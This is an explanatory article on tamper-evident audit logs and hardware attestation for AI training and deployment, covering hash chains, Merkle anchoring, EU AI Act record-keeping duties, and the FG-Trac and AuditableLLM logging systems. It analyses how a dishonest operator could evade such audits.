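# Audit logs that depend on an honest operator, and hardware attestation as a remedy

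## What audit logs and hardware attestation can each prove

An audit log, or audit trail, is a time-ordered record of what a system did and what people did to it, kept so that others can check it later. Banks and operators of computer networks have long kept such records, and some AI developers now keep them for the training, testing and use of their models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail for language models as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as a training run or a new dataset, to the people who approved them. A tamper-evident record can still be changed, but the change will show.

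Remote attestation is a separate technique with a related purpose. A processor signs a statement about the software loaded into it, and someone elsewhere checks the signature before relying on that machine.

Audit logs and hardware attestation matter to AI oversight because regulators, customers and auditors can rarely watch the machines run, and have to judge from what the operator gives them. The operator is whoever runs the system and controls its software, and sometimes its hardware. An audit log can show that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but with an ordinary log, outsiders still have to trust that the operator recorded everything and did so truthfully. Hardware attestation can remove some of the need for that trust.

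### One event on its way into a log

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) on customer letters. The compliance office has approved one file, letters-A. At 10:15 one morning, the training program opens another file, letters-B, which nobody approved. An auditor who arrives six months later would want to know about this.

The log records that a file was opened only if somebody has added code to the training program that detects this and writes an entry. Such code is called instrumentation. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a logging system for training whose instrumentation consists of hooks, which are small functions that run each time the program handles a batch of data. In the company's case, the hook records the time, the run number, the file name and a digest of the file's contents. A digest,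 or hash, is a short string that a hash function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, the most commonly used hash function, always returns 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

The next step is commitment, in which the program computes a digest of the entry, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its digest. The entry then goes into storage, usually an append-only store, which accepts new entries and offers no command for altering old ones. That protection is weak on its own, since whoever administers the disk can often bypass the store's software. The last step is verification, in which the auditor receives the entries, recomputes the digests and compares them with those the operator committed to.

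The operator wrote the hook, runs the program, computes the digests and owns the disk. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor's work starts only at verification.

A hash chain is the simplest way to commit to a whole log. Each entry includes the digest of the one before it. With H for the hash function, e(n) for the content of entry n and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the digest after entry n is

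h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ e(n) ).

*AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a logging framework for updates to language models, uses a slightly more elaborate formula. It first hashes together a description of the update, a digest of the change in the model's parameters and the time, then joins the result to the previous digest. The simple form is enough to show how a chain behaves, so the example below uses it. The digests in the example are invented and have four characters, whereas a SHA-256 digest has 64 in hexadecimal.

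| Entry | Content | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, compliance office approves letters-A | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:15, run 42 opens letters-B | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 16:40, run 42 ends and saves the model | b940 | 3fa2 |

Some months later, the company changes "letters-B" to "letters-A" in entry 2. The auditor recomputes the chain. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but the altered entry 2 gives 5d07 where the log has b940, which reveals the edit. The company could also replace b940 with 5d07, but the digest of entry 3 depends on that value and would change from 3fa2 to e618. Anyone who had kept a copy of 3fa2 would notice. Keeping that one short string is therefore enough to detect a change to any earlier entry, and the company would have to break SHA-256 to rewrite the log without changing the string.

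If someone instead switches the hook off before the same morning's run, the program opens letters-B without logging it. The entry for the end of the run then directly follows entry 1, and its digest is, say, 91d8. The auditor recomputes 7c1e and then 91d8, and both match. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the program assigns numbers as it writes, so the last entry becomes number 2. Lodging 91d8 with a notary that evening would not reveal it either.

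An alert auditor might still ask how run 42 could end without opening a file. Rules that require certain events to appear together make it riskier to simply leave an entry out. But a dishonest operator can work out from the same rules which false entry to supply instead, in this case "run 42 opens letters-A", and a chain that contains this entry also verifies.

### Merkle roots and anchoring

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain from a trusted digest. This is slow for a long log and may expose entries the auditor should not see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, gives an example with four records. The software hashes them separately to get digests A, B, D and F. It then hashes A with B to get C, D with F to get G, and C with G to get the Merkle root, the single digest at the top. A change to any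 record alters every digest above it, including the root.

To prove that record 1 belongs to the set, the operator gives the auditor record 1 and the digests B and G. The auditor hashes record 1 to get A, combines A with B to get C, combines C with G, and checks that the result equals the root. The auditor does not need to see records 2, 3 and 4. The number of digests required grows with the logarithm of the size of the log, so a proof takes two digests for four records and about twenty for a million.

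*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a log built on such a tree for cases where the party keeping the log is not trusted. That party must prove that an event logged earlier is still there, and that the current log is consistent with the log an auditor saw before. The proofs take little computation, and Crosby and Wallach's implementation logged more than 1,750 events a second and handled more than 8,000 audits a second. But someone has to ask for the proofs, and an auditor must have kept an earlier root to ask for a proof of consistency.

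If nobody outside has kept a digest, the operator can edit entry 2, recompute everything after it and delete the old version. An auditor who first sees the log after that finds a consistent chain ending in e618 and has no reason to suspect that it once ended in 3fa2. The chain that Li and colleagues describe has this weakness unless an outsider collects its latest digest from time to time, because it stays inside the provider's own infrastructure.

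The remedy is anchoring, in which the operator regularly places the latest digest or root with an outside party or on a public ledger, where the operator can no longer change it. FG-Trac writes its Merkle roots to a blockchain, which Chen and colleagues compare to a public notary. Only the root goes on the blockchain, so the entries stay private and the ledger cost is the same for ten entries as for ten million. A public anchor also makes it hard for the operator to show two auditors different logs, provided both look up the same root.

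An anchor proves that the entries existed by the time they were anchored, but not that the events happened at the times recorded. The operator can also rewrite entries before anchoring them, so a company that anchors its log every midnight can change any of that day's entries until then.

### Four failures and two kinds of operator

Chains, trees and anchors all expose changes made after commitment. A dishonest operator can mislead an auditor in at least four ways without making such a change.

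- A suppressed event: something happens on the logged system and no entry follows, because someone has switched off or bypassed the instrumentation.
- A false entry: the log has an entry for the event, but the content is untrue, as when the program opens letters-B and the entry names letters-A.
- A fabricated history: the operator composes a whole series of consistent entries for work that never took place, or that took place differently. Anchoring makes this hard to do in retrospect, since the digests would have had to reach the outside party on the right dates. An operator who plans ahead can anchor the fiction as it goes along.
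- A run on equipment that no log covers: the company trains on letters-B using other servers, which have no hooks. The log of the main servers is then complete and truthful, and the auditor still does not learn of the run.

How much these failures matter depends on the kind of operator. Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the prescribed steps but may try to learn more than it should from the data it handles. The literature on AI logs emphasizes the first part of that definition, that the operator follows the steps. Li and colleagues assume a provider that executes every update correctly and has to demonstrate compliance, but may later try to alter or hide records. A malicious operator may skip, disable or falsify any step, including logging.

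A hash chain with outside anchors is nearly sufficient against an honest-but-curious operator, because the entries were true when written and the chain only has to detect later changes. If the operator is malicious, the chain still only detects later changes to whatever the operator chose to write. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac does not address operators who bypass or suppress logging before commitment, and they suggest trusted hardware as a remedy.

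### Logging on a machine that someone else controls

The distinction between altering a log after it is written and recording false information in the first place long predates AI logs. Security researchers drew it in the 1990s while studying intruders who break into a computer and want to erase their traces. If the machine protects its log with a secret key, an intruder can find the key there and forge any entry. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) develops a general defence in which the key changes continually, so a thief who obtains the current key cannot undo the protection that earlier keys gave. One of its applications is the access log of a machine that someone might break into.

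Schneier and Kelsey gave a full protocol in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). An untrusted machine, U, keeps the log and only occasionally communicates with a trusted machine, T. They start with a shared secret key, A(0). For each entry j, U encrypts the data, extends a hash chain to a new value, Y(j), and tags Y(j) with a message authentication code that only a holder of the current key, A(j), can produce. U then hashes A(j) to get the next key, A(j+1), and erases A(j).

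An intruder who takes over U after entry 100 finds the key A(101). Because hash functions are one-way, he cannot use it to compute A(100) or any earlier key, so he can neither read the first hundred entries nor forge substitutes for them. He can delete them, but T knows A(0), can compute every later key from it, and will find the gap when U next reports. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, U also commits to the starting key before it logs anything of consequence, which exposes the loss of the entire file, and a proper closing entry stops the intruder from passing off a shortened log as a finished one. An intruder who arrives in the short interval after U has written an entry and before it has replaced the key can change that one entry.

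The paper sets out the scheme's limits near the beginning. No security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, since from then on U writes whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can reveal deletion, but preventing it takes physical means such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. (A footnote mentions that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.) The scheme is unnecessary if U always has a fast and reliable connection to T, because U can then send each entry away as soon as it exists. In a 2006 mailing list message, reproduced by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey restated the main caveat that the technique is useful only if the machine keeping the log is still honest when it writes an entry.

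This scheme also makes public oversight difficult, because checking a tag requires the secret key, and anyone who has the key can also make tags. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticize shared-key schemes for this lack of public verification and for relying on a trusted server. Digital signatures allow public verification, because anyone can check them with a public key, but signing and checking take more computation.

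The result protects only log entries made before a takeover. An AI company that keeps its own records and means to deceive from the outset has been in control since the first entry, so none of its entries are protected. Schneier and Kelsey also considered a less extreme case, in which a marginally trusted person runs the computer and later wants to "rewrite history". The scheme protects entries made before that person decides to do so. Crosby and Wallach likewise protect events from before the logger becomes dishonest, and they add that nobody knows when that happens. They also trust the clients, the machines that send events to the logger. In a training cluster, the same company usually owns both the machines that report events and the machine that stores them, so this assumption means trusting the party that an outside auditor worries about.

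### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

To do better, an auditor needs some assurance about the program that writes the entries, at the time it writes them. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are an attempt to provide it. A TEE is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the technique in a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that manages several virtual machines on one computer, can read it. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions. A running instance is called an enclave, and the industry calls running workloads this way confidential computing.

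Isolation is of little use to someone far away who cannot tell whether the program is in an enclave or which program it is. Remote attestation supplies that information. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The Attester is the machine in question, and it produces Evidence about itself. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues a result, which the Relying Party uses to make a decision. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to produce genuine Evidence, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the values that a sound machine should report. One organisation may fill several roles. In the running example, the company's server is the Attester, the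 chip maker is the Endorser, and the auditor is the Relying Party and, with the right software, also the Verifier.

The procedure starts with measurement. When the company launches its training program in an enclave, the processor hashes the initial code and configuration, including the logging hook. Suppose the hash is 4e9b. Many machines measure code in layers. In one example from the RFC, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting that. No other layer measures the lowest one, which is a root of trust, so a Verifier has to rely on the Endorser to vouch for it.

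The processor then signs the measurement with an attestation key. The measured program must not have access to this key, or it could forge Evidence about itself. In many uses, the machine's owner must not be able to extract the key either, which is hard to prevent when the owner has physical access to the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession allows a number of attacks, and that a Verifier may therefore trust devices on its own premises but not identical ones elsewhere.

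The auditor has never encountered this particular processor and cannot yet recognize its signature, but does have the manufacturer's public key. The manufacturer has signed a certificate for the processor's key, sometimes through intermediate certificates, and the auditor follows the chain from the signature on the report up to the manufacturer. All later confidence depends on this chain. Someone who steals an attestation key, or interferes with the factory process that installs such keys, can forge Evidence that passes the auditor's checks.

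After confirming that the signature is valid, the Verifier compares the measurement, 4e9b, with the reference value. If the company had removed the hook from the program before launch, the changed code would have produced a different measurement, perhaps d130, and the comparison would have failed. The hash chain alone could not have revealed that change.

The source of the reference value matters a good deal, because nobody can tell from the string 4e9b what the program does. Somebody has to read the source code, check that the hook is there and logs what it should, build the program and compute the measurement it should produce. If the company alone does this, the auditor learns only that the company is running the program it declared. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency that runs the model also maintains the list of approved values, and would prefer an independent body to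 keep it. The design also puts the list in a transparency log, which is public and append-only, so that the agency cannot change the list afterwards without being noticed.

A report also needs to be fresh, because an operator could replace the program and present last month's report, whose signature is still valid. The usual precaution is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the Verifier sends and the processor signs along with the measurement. If a report contains the right nonce, the processor must have signed it after the Verifier generated the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs have access only to a clock outside their own boundary. The other is an epoch identifier, a value that a distributor periodically sends to all parties and that they can use more than once. Even with these methods,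 attestation does not monitor the machine continuously. The processor may have taken the measurement at start-up, long before it signed the report, and the machine's state may change just after the signature.

An attestation made at 10:00 is therefore evidence about the entry written at 10:15 only if something connects the two. In Bicakci's design, the enclave generates a fresh signing key when it starts, and the attestation report certifies that the key belongs to the measured program. The enclave then signs each output together with digests of the input and the approved configuration. In the training log, these signatures would let an auditor check that entry 2 came from the program with measurement 4e9b and that nobody altered the entry on its way to storage.

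A valid signature, a matching measurement and a fresh nonce together support the conclusion that a genuine processor from this manufacturer loaded this code. They do not show that the code works correctly. A hook that misses half of the relevant events still has a stable measurement, so if the reviewer overlooked the fault, the comparison succeeds every time. Bicakci makes the same point about the language model itself, since a poorly trained model will produce attestable but poor evaluations.

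Attestation can rule out false entries that originate in the measured program, but not those that originate in the inputs the operator gives it. If the company renames letters-B to letters-A before passing the file to the enclave, the measured program will log the wrong name. A digest of the file's contents catches this only if the auditor has an independent digest of the approved letters to compare it with. Bicakci's design has a similar weakness. The software that receives the proposals, hashes them and strips out hidden text runs outside the enclave, and someone who compromised its log could withhold part of a proposal from the model.

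The conclusion also covers only one machine. The company can run the approved program in its enclave, with every entry signed and anchored, and use ordinary servers in another building to train on letters-B. Evidence from the enclave contains no information about those servers. To find the other run, the auditor would need a way to learn what equipment the company has and what that equipment is doing, which a signature from a machine the company chose to present does not provide.

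## LLM audit trails and the record-keeping that the EU AI Act requires

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose runs as ordinary software, without an enclave or hardware attestation. They designed it for organisations that use language models, where often nobody can say after something goes wrong which version of the model was live, what data went into it or who approved it. These facts are often spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some were never written down. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to keep them in one chronological record.

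### Emitters, approvals and the store

The design starts with emitters, instrumentation that produces a structured record when something happens at a given stage of a model's life. In training, they record the start and end of each run, the test results and every saved copy of the model, along with the versions of the code and data. At deployment, they record which model went live, for which users and with which prompt templates (standing text that the software combines with a user's question). Once the model is in use, they record requests, responses, incidents and each time a guardrail (a filter for unwanted content) blocks something. Each record carries identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an auditor can later retrieve all the records for any one of them.

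People add entries too. An approval might authorize a dataset or a release, and a risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An "attestation" in this design is a person's statement, for example about a dataset's licence, and does not involve hardware. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason, the conditions and any supporting documents. Existing experiment-tracking tools handle technical details well, but they often don't record who approved a change and why.

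Recording approvals and technical events together makes some gaps easy to find. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the rules for a high-risk sector could require an approval before every completed deployment, and an auditor could then search for deployments without one. If somebody adds the approval afterwards, it appears after the deployment in the hash chain, even if it is backdated.

The records go into an append-only store, which can be a database with write-once settings, a set of plain files, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. The auditor's interface reads from the store to check the chain, filter the events for one model, compare two versions and export a selection for a regulator. Exports can add their own entries to record who looked at what.

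### The prototype

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this design as an open-source Python library, llm-audit-trail. For training, it works with Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used program for fine-tuning models. The Trainer can run added functions, called callbacks, at set points. Once a developer adds the library's callback, the callback writes an entry when the run starts, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation and saved checkpoint, and when the run ends. The entries include settings such as the learning rate and random seed, and the latest accuracy or loss. A separate function registers datasets, recording their origin, version, number of rows and, optionally, a digest of their contents.

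For a model in use, the library supplies middleware for FastAPI, a framework for web services. Middleware is code that every request and response passes through. The library's version records the time taken and a digest of each request and response, and it can also store a short preview of the text. The digests keep customers' words out of the log, but an investigator can't recover a conversation from them. An investigator who has a transcript from another source can hash it and see whether it matches.

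Compliance staff use three typed commands (approve, waive and attest) and do not have to touch the application's code. The commands prompt for the required details and write to the same file as the callback and the middleware.

The file is plain text with one record per line. The records form a SHA-256 hash chain, in which the first record uses the word GENESIS in place of a previous digest. The function verify_log replays the chain and reports whether every digest matches, how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. The prototype does not encrypt the file or control who can read it. Ojewale and colleagues leave trials with working developers, auditors and regulators to later research, so the prototype mainly shows that such a log is easy to add.

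### An investigation at a bank

The paper illustrates the design with an imaginary bank that deploys a chatbot, BankGPT, to answer questions about mortgages. The bank buys a base model and fine-tunes it on customer service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Months later, a customer follows the chatbot's guidance, but the bank's underwriters find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on a complaint about the advice, and the bank opens a review.

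With an audit trail, the reviewers can filter the log by the chatbot's identifier and look at the weeks around the conversation.

| What the reviewers want to know | Entries that would tell them |
|---|---|
| Which data and code produced the model | Start and end of fine-tuning |
| How well it performed at sign-off | Evaluation |
| Which customers could use it, and when | Completed deployment, change of rollout |
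| Which prompts and settings were live | Change of serving configuration |
| Who allowed the release, and on what conditions | Approval, risk waiver |

This would spare the bank much of the investigation. The reviewers would still need the conversation and interviews with staff to find out why this customer received bad advice, because, as Ojewale and colleagues state, a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

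The example assumes the bank wants to know what happened. Suppose instead it had used a more aggressive sales prompt for a week, regretted it, and hoped its regulator would not find out.

### "Complete relative to the stored log"

According to Ojewale and colleagues, replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail since it was written, and that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". The only input to verify_log is the location of the log file, so the function can compare the file's entries with each other but not with what happened at the bank. If the bank kept the change of prompt out of the log, the check would still succeed, just as it does when someone switches off the hook that should log letters-B.

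Entries can also go missing by accident. The callback covers only runs that a developer has attached it to. An engineer who fixes an urgent fault by editing a settings file by hand may bypass the software that would have reported the change. An auditor who discovers the gap cannot tell from the log whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

Even the narrower claim, that replaying the chain reveals alteration and truncation, is only partly true of the prototype. Anyone who can write to the file can edit it and recompute the chain. If the most recent entries are missing, the shorter file is still internally consistent. The verifier would report fewer events, but the auditor would need another source for the correct number. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 protocol handled shortened logs with a closing entry, which the prototype does not have.

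One of the paper's two optional reinforcements is for each writer, or each organisation, to sign its own entries. The bank could then not rewrite an entry that its model supplier had signed. Signatures would also strengthen the approvals, since the prototype asks for the approver's name and the paper describes no check that the person typing is that approver. This helps only if approvers control their own keys, because a bank that holds everybody's keys can sign a false log.

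The other way to strengthen the log is to anchor it with an external timestamping or transparency service. That would make up for the prototype's weakness against rewriting and shortening, but it would not help the regulator find the sales prompt, because the bank never logged it.

A second organisation's records could come closer to showing that something is missing. The paper's other example is a hospital system that uses NoteAssist, an assistant that a vendor has fine-tuned to draft notes of patients' visits. The vendor and the hospital would each keep a trail. If the vendor's trail showed that a new version went to the hospital in March and the hospital's showed no deployment, an auditor could ask about the discrepancy. The two need not exchange raw logs, because each can publish signed pointers, which are references to particular entries with a few harmless details such as the model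 version. The comparison works only if the two do not coordinate their accounts, and only for events that leave a trace with both. The bank, for example, could change its own prompt without any supplier noticing.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Ojewale and colleagues present their framework partly as a way to meet legal record-keeping duties, especially those in the EU AI Act. The Act's duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and parts of law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, for which other EU laws already set safety rules. A chatbot that only explained mortgages would probably fall outside both lists. BankGPT also estimates what customers can afford, so whether it is high-risk would depend on how the bank uses the estimates.

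The EU AI Act's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This is a requirement on the system's design, and it falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. For most systems the law does not list the events. Instead, the EU AI Act names the purposes that the log must serve:

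- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

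These provisions concern how a system functions, and they fit its use better than its training. If a company opens an unapproved file of customer letters while developing a model, Article 12 probably does not require a log entry. The Act deals with training data mainly through separate rules on data governance and technical documentation, which the provider writes. Retraining a system already on the market is a less clear case, because it might count as a substantial modification.

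*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from human oversight that nobody really exercised. Even an entirely honest hospital could log every draft that NoteAssist produced and still have no record of whether a doctor read it.

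### Who keeps the logs, and who can ask for them

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other European or national law says otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's working notes on compliance, divides the duty between provider and deployer in the same way. In practice, control depends on where the system runs. A provider that hosts the system may hold most of the logs, while a hospital that runs the software on its own servers holds them itself.

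The six-month minimum is short for some investigations. Harm from a lending or medical system can take longer to surface, and by then a company that kept its logs only that long could lawfully have deleted the relevant entries. Financial law may require banks to keep their logs longer.

Article 21 obliges a provider to give a competent authority access to its logs on a reasoned request, but it gives no such access to customers, researchers or private auditors. Supplying an authority with incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. That gives companies a reason not to falsify a log, although an authority can fine them only if it discovers the falsification.

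Article 12 does not require tamper evidence such as a hash chain, signature or outside copy, so a company could comply with an ordinary log file that its administrators can edit. The Act's cybersecurity rules, in Article 15, require resilience against unauthorised third parties, which does not cover a company that edits its own records. Article 12 also does not require independent attestation, whether from hardware or from an auditor. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider itself assesses whether its system meets the Act's requirements. Ojewale and colleagues read Article 12 as allowing regulators to verify whether a system operated as intended, but regulators can do so only to the extent that the company's log is complete and accurate.

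None of these duties applies yet. Under the original EU AI Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The 2026 amendments postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

### The standard on AI logging

The law's general wording leaves much to technical standards. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC are preparing together. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. In September, ISO/IEC's entry in an online catalogue of standards still listed it as a final draft.

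According to Smith, ISO/IEC's logging standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), supplies the technical content for prEN 18229-1, a European standard at an earlier stage of development. The European standard refers to the international one and maps its own clauses onto the AI Act. A provider that follows a standard with such a mapping is presumed to comply with the law, but standards are voluntary and a provider may show compliance in some other way. A catalogue entry from early 2026 gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO/IEC standard. That would leave less than six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

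It is unclear from the public description whether the standard will require tamper evidence. According to the official abstract, the standard will set out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The abstract does not mention tamper evidence or attestation, but it is only two sentences long, and the detailed clauses could still require some protection of the log.

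### Outside auditors in the United States

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from external watchdogs to the companies that develop and deploy AI. The United States has recently moved to bring in outsiders on a voluntary basis. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI).

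*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then also check the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

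Mascellino's account mentions no duty to keep logs, protect them from alteration or give the auditor access to them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far the oversight extends. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the omissions are real. Desai also argues that an evaluator needs sufficient evidence and the freedom to report unwelcome findings. Rules on conflicts of interest would not secure that evidence, because an auditor with no ties to a company may still depend on that company for every record.

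*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could use the January standards to settle which events they log and what an auditor may see, but the published commitments do not require this.

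## FG-Trac and AuditableLLM: two training logs that depend on an honest operator

Ojewale and colleagues' prototype records training runs only in outline, so a customer could not learn from it whether the company trained on her letter. Two research systems record training in finer detail. FG-Trac (Chen et al., released in January 2026 and accepted at The Web Conference 2026) tracks individual samples in a dataset, such as an image, a letter or a medical record. AuditableLLM (Li et al., December 2025) tracks updates, the small changes that each training step makes to a model's parameters. Both papers test their logs on real training runs and state which dishonest operators they do not consider.

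### What FG-Trac records about each sample

Chen and colleagues want people to be able to find out whether a developer used their data, when, and with what effect on the model. Existing tools such as MLflow keep track of settings and model versions but reveal little about single samples. FG-Trac's hooks write five types of entry:

- User mapping. When data arrives, FG-Trac gives each person a pseudonym, which is the SHA-256 digest of an identifier.
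- Training role. This entry states whether the sample went into the training, validation or test set.
- Modality attention. Some models combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans and personal details. For these, FG-Trac can record how much weight the model gave to each kind.
- Contribution score. This is an estimate of how much one training sample helped or hindered the model's prediction for another sample.
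- Training action. These entries hold timestamps, computing costs, model versions and the main events of a run, and they tie the other entries to that run.

If the company in the earlier example used FG-Trac, a customer's letter would get a pseudonym on arrival and a log entry recording that it was in the training set. The program would add more entries as it handled batches containing the letter. Searching for the pseudonym would bring up all of the letter's entries.

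### How the contribution score works

The score comes from TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent*, introduced for estimating how a training sample influences a prediction. It starts from a single training step. A model's loss on a sample measures how wrong its prediction is, and the gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. In plain gradient descent, training on sample j moves the parameters a small distance against that sample's gradient:

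θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t, j)

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t, η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g(t, j) for the gradient of the loss on sample j. The same step also changes the loss on every other sample. For a small step, the change in the loss on sample i is approximately

−η · [ g(t, i) · g(t, j) ]

The expression in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Training on j lowered the loss on i if the dot product is positive and raised it if the dot product is negative.

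Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, −1) for a training letter and (2, −1) for a second letter whose prediction interests us. The dot product is 1×2 + (−1)×(−1) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the first letter moves the parameters by (−0.1, +0.1). This changes the loss on the second letter by about 2×(−0.1) + (−1)×0.1 = −0.3, which is the negative of the learning rate times the dot product.

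Repeating this calculation at every training step would take too long, so FG-Trac uses a cheaper version of TracIn that looks only at a few saved checkpoints. With C for the set of checkpoints, the score is

I(j → i) = Σ g(c, i) · g(c, j), summed over every checkpoint c in C.

Chen and colleagues use three checkpoints in all their experiments, chosen at points where validation loss had fallen substantially. They compute gradients only for the model's final layer, which saves time and storage.

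These shortcuts make the score approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using gradients only at selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

The version of the formula in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also multiplies each term by the learning rate at that checkpoint, which FG-Trac's printed formula omits. The omission does not affect the ranking of samples if the rate stays constant, but if the rate falls during training, late checkpoints count for more than they should.

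A contribution score also isn't evidence that the program trained on a sample, because anyone with a checkpoint can compute the gradient for any letter, including one that was never used in training. That evidence has to come from the training entries, which the operator's hooks write.

### Committing the entries and answering queries

FG-Trac collects its log entries into batches and periodically commits their Merkle root to a blockchain. The entries stay in encrypted files, which grow with the number of recorded events.

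To see a sample's history, a user submits the sample's pseudonym and an access key to FG-Trac's query module. The module retrieves the matching entries with their Merkle proofs, recomputes the root and compares it with the one on the blockchain. If the two roots are the same, the module releases the entries. Otherwise it withholds them and warns the user that somebody may have tampered with the log.

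Chen and colleagues demonstrate such a query for one participant in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The answer gives the participant's role in training, the times of the recorded events and the last epoch (pass through the training data) that used the record. The model weighted the brain scan at 0.53 and the personal details at 0.47. The participant's record had a positive influence on the predictions for 22 other people and a negative influence on those for 36, with a net score of 7,486.968. The score has no natural unit, so a participant would learn little from it without other people's scores to compare it with.

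### Tests on photographs and brain scans

Chen and colleagues first tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They trained a simple image classifier from a PyTorch tutorial for 100 epochs, once with FG-Trac and once without. They then added FG-Trac to MM-GTUNets, a model that predicts a diagnosis from brain scans and personal details, and trained the model on two medical datasets, ABIDE (autism) and ADHD-200.

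| Dataset | Samples | Accuracy without and with logging | Time per epoch without and with logging | Size of ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.764, 0.762 | 9.31 s, 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE | 871 | 0.820, 0.820 | 0.53 s, 1.31 s | 1.07 GB |
| ADHD-200 | 582 | 0.824, 0.827 | 0.28 s, 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

On CIFAR-10, logging lengthened an epoch by less than 2%, which is within the variation between epochs. On ABIDE and ADHD-200, epochs took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long, but the added time was under a second per epoch. Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdown to logging every batch and storing gradients for the contribution scores. Predictions with the finished model took practically the same time with or without logging.

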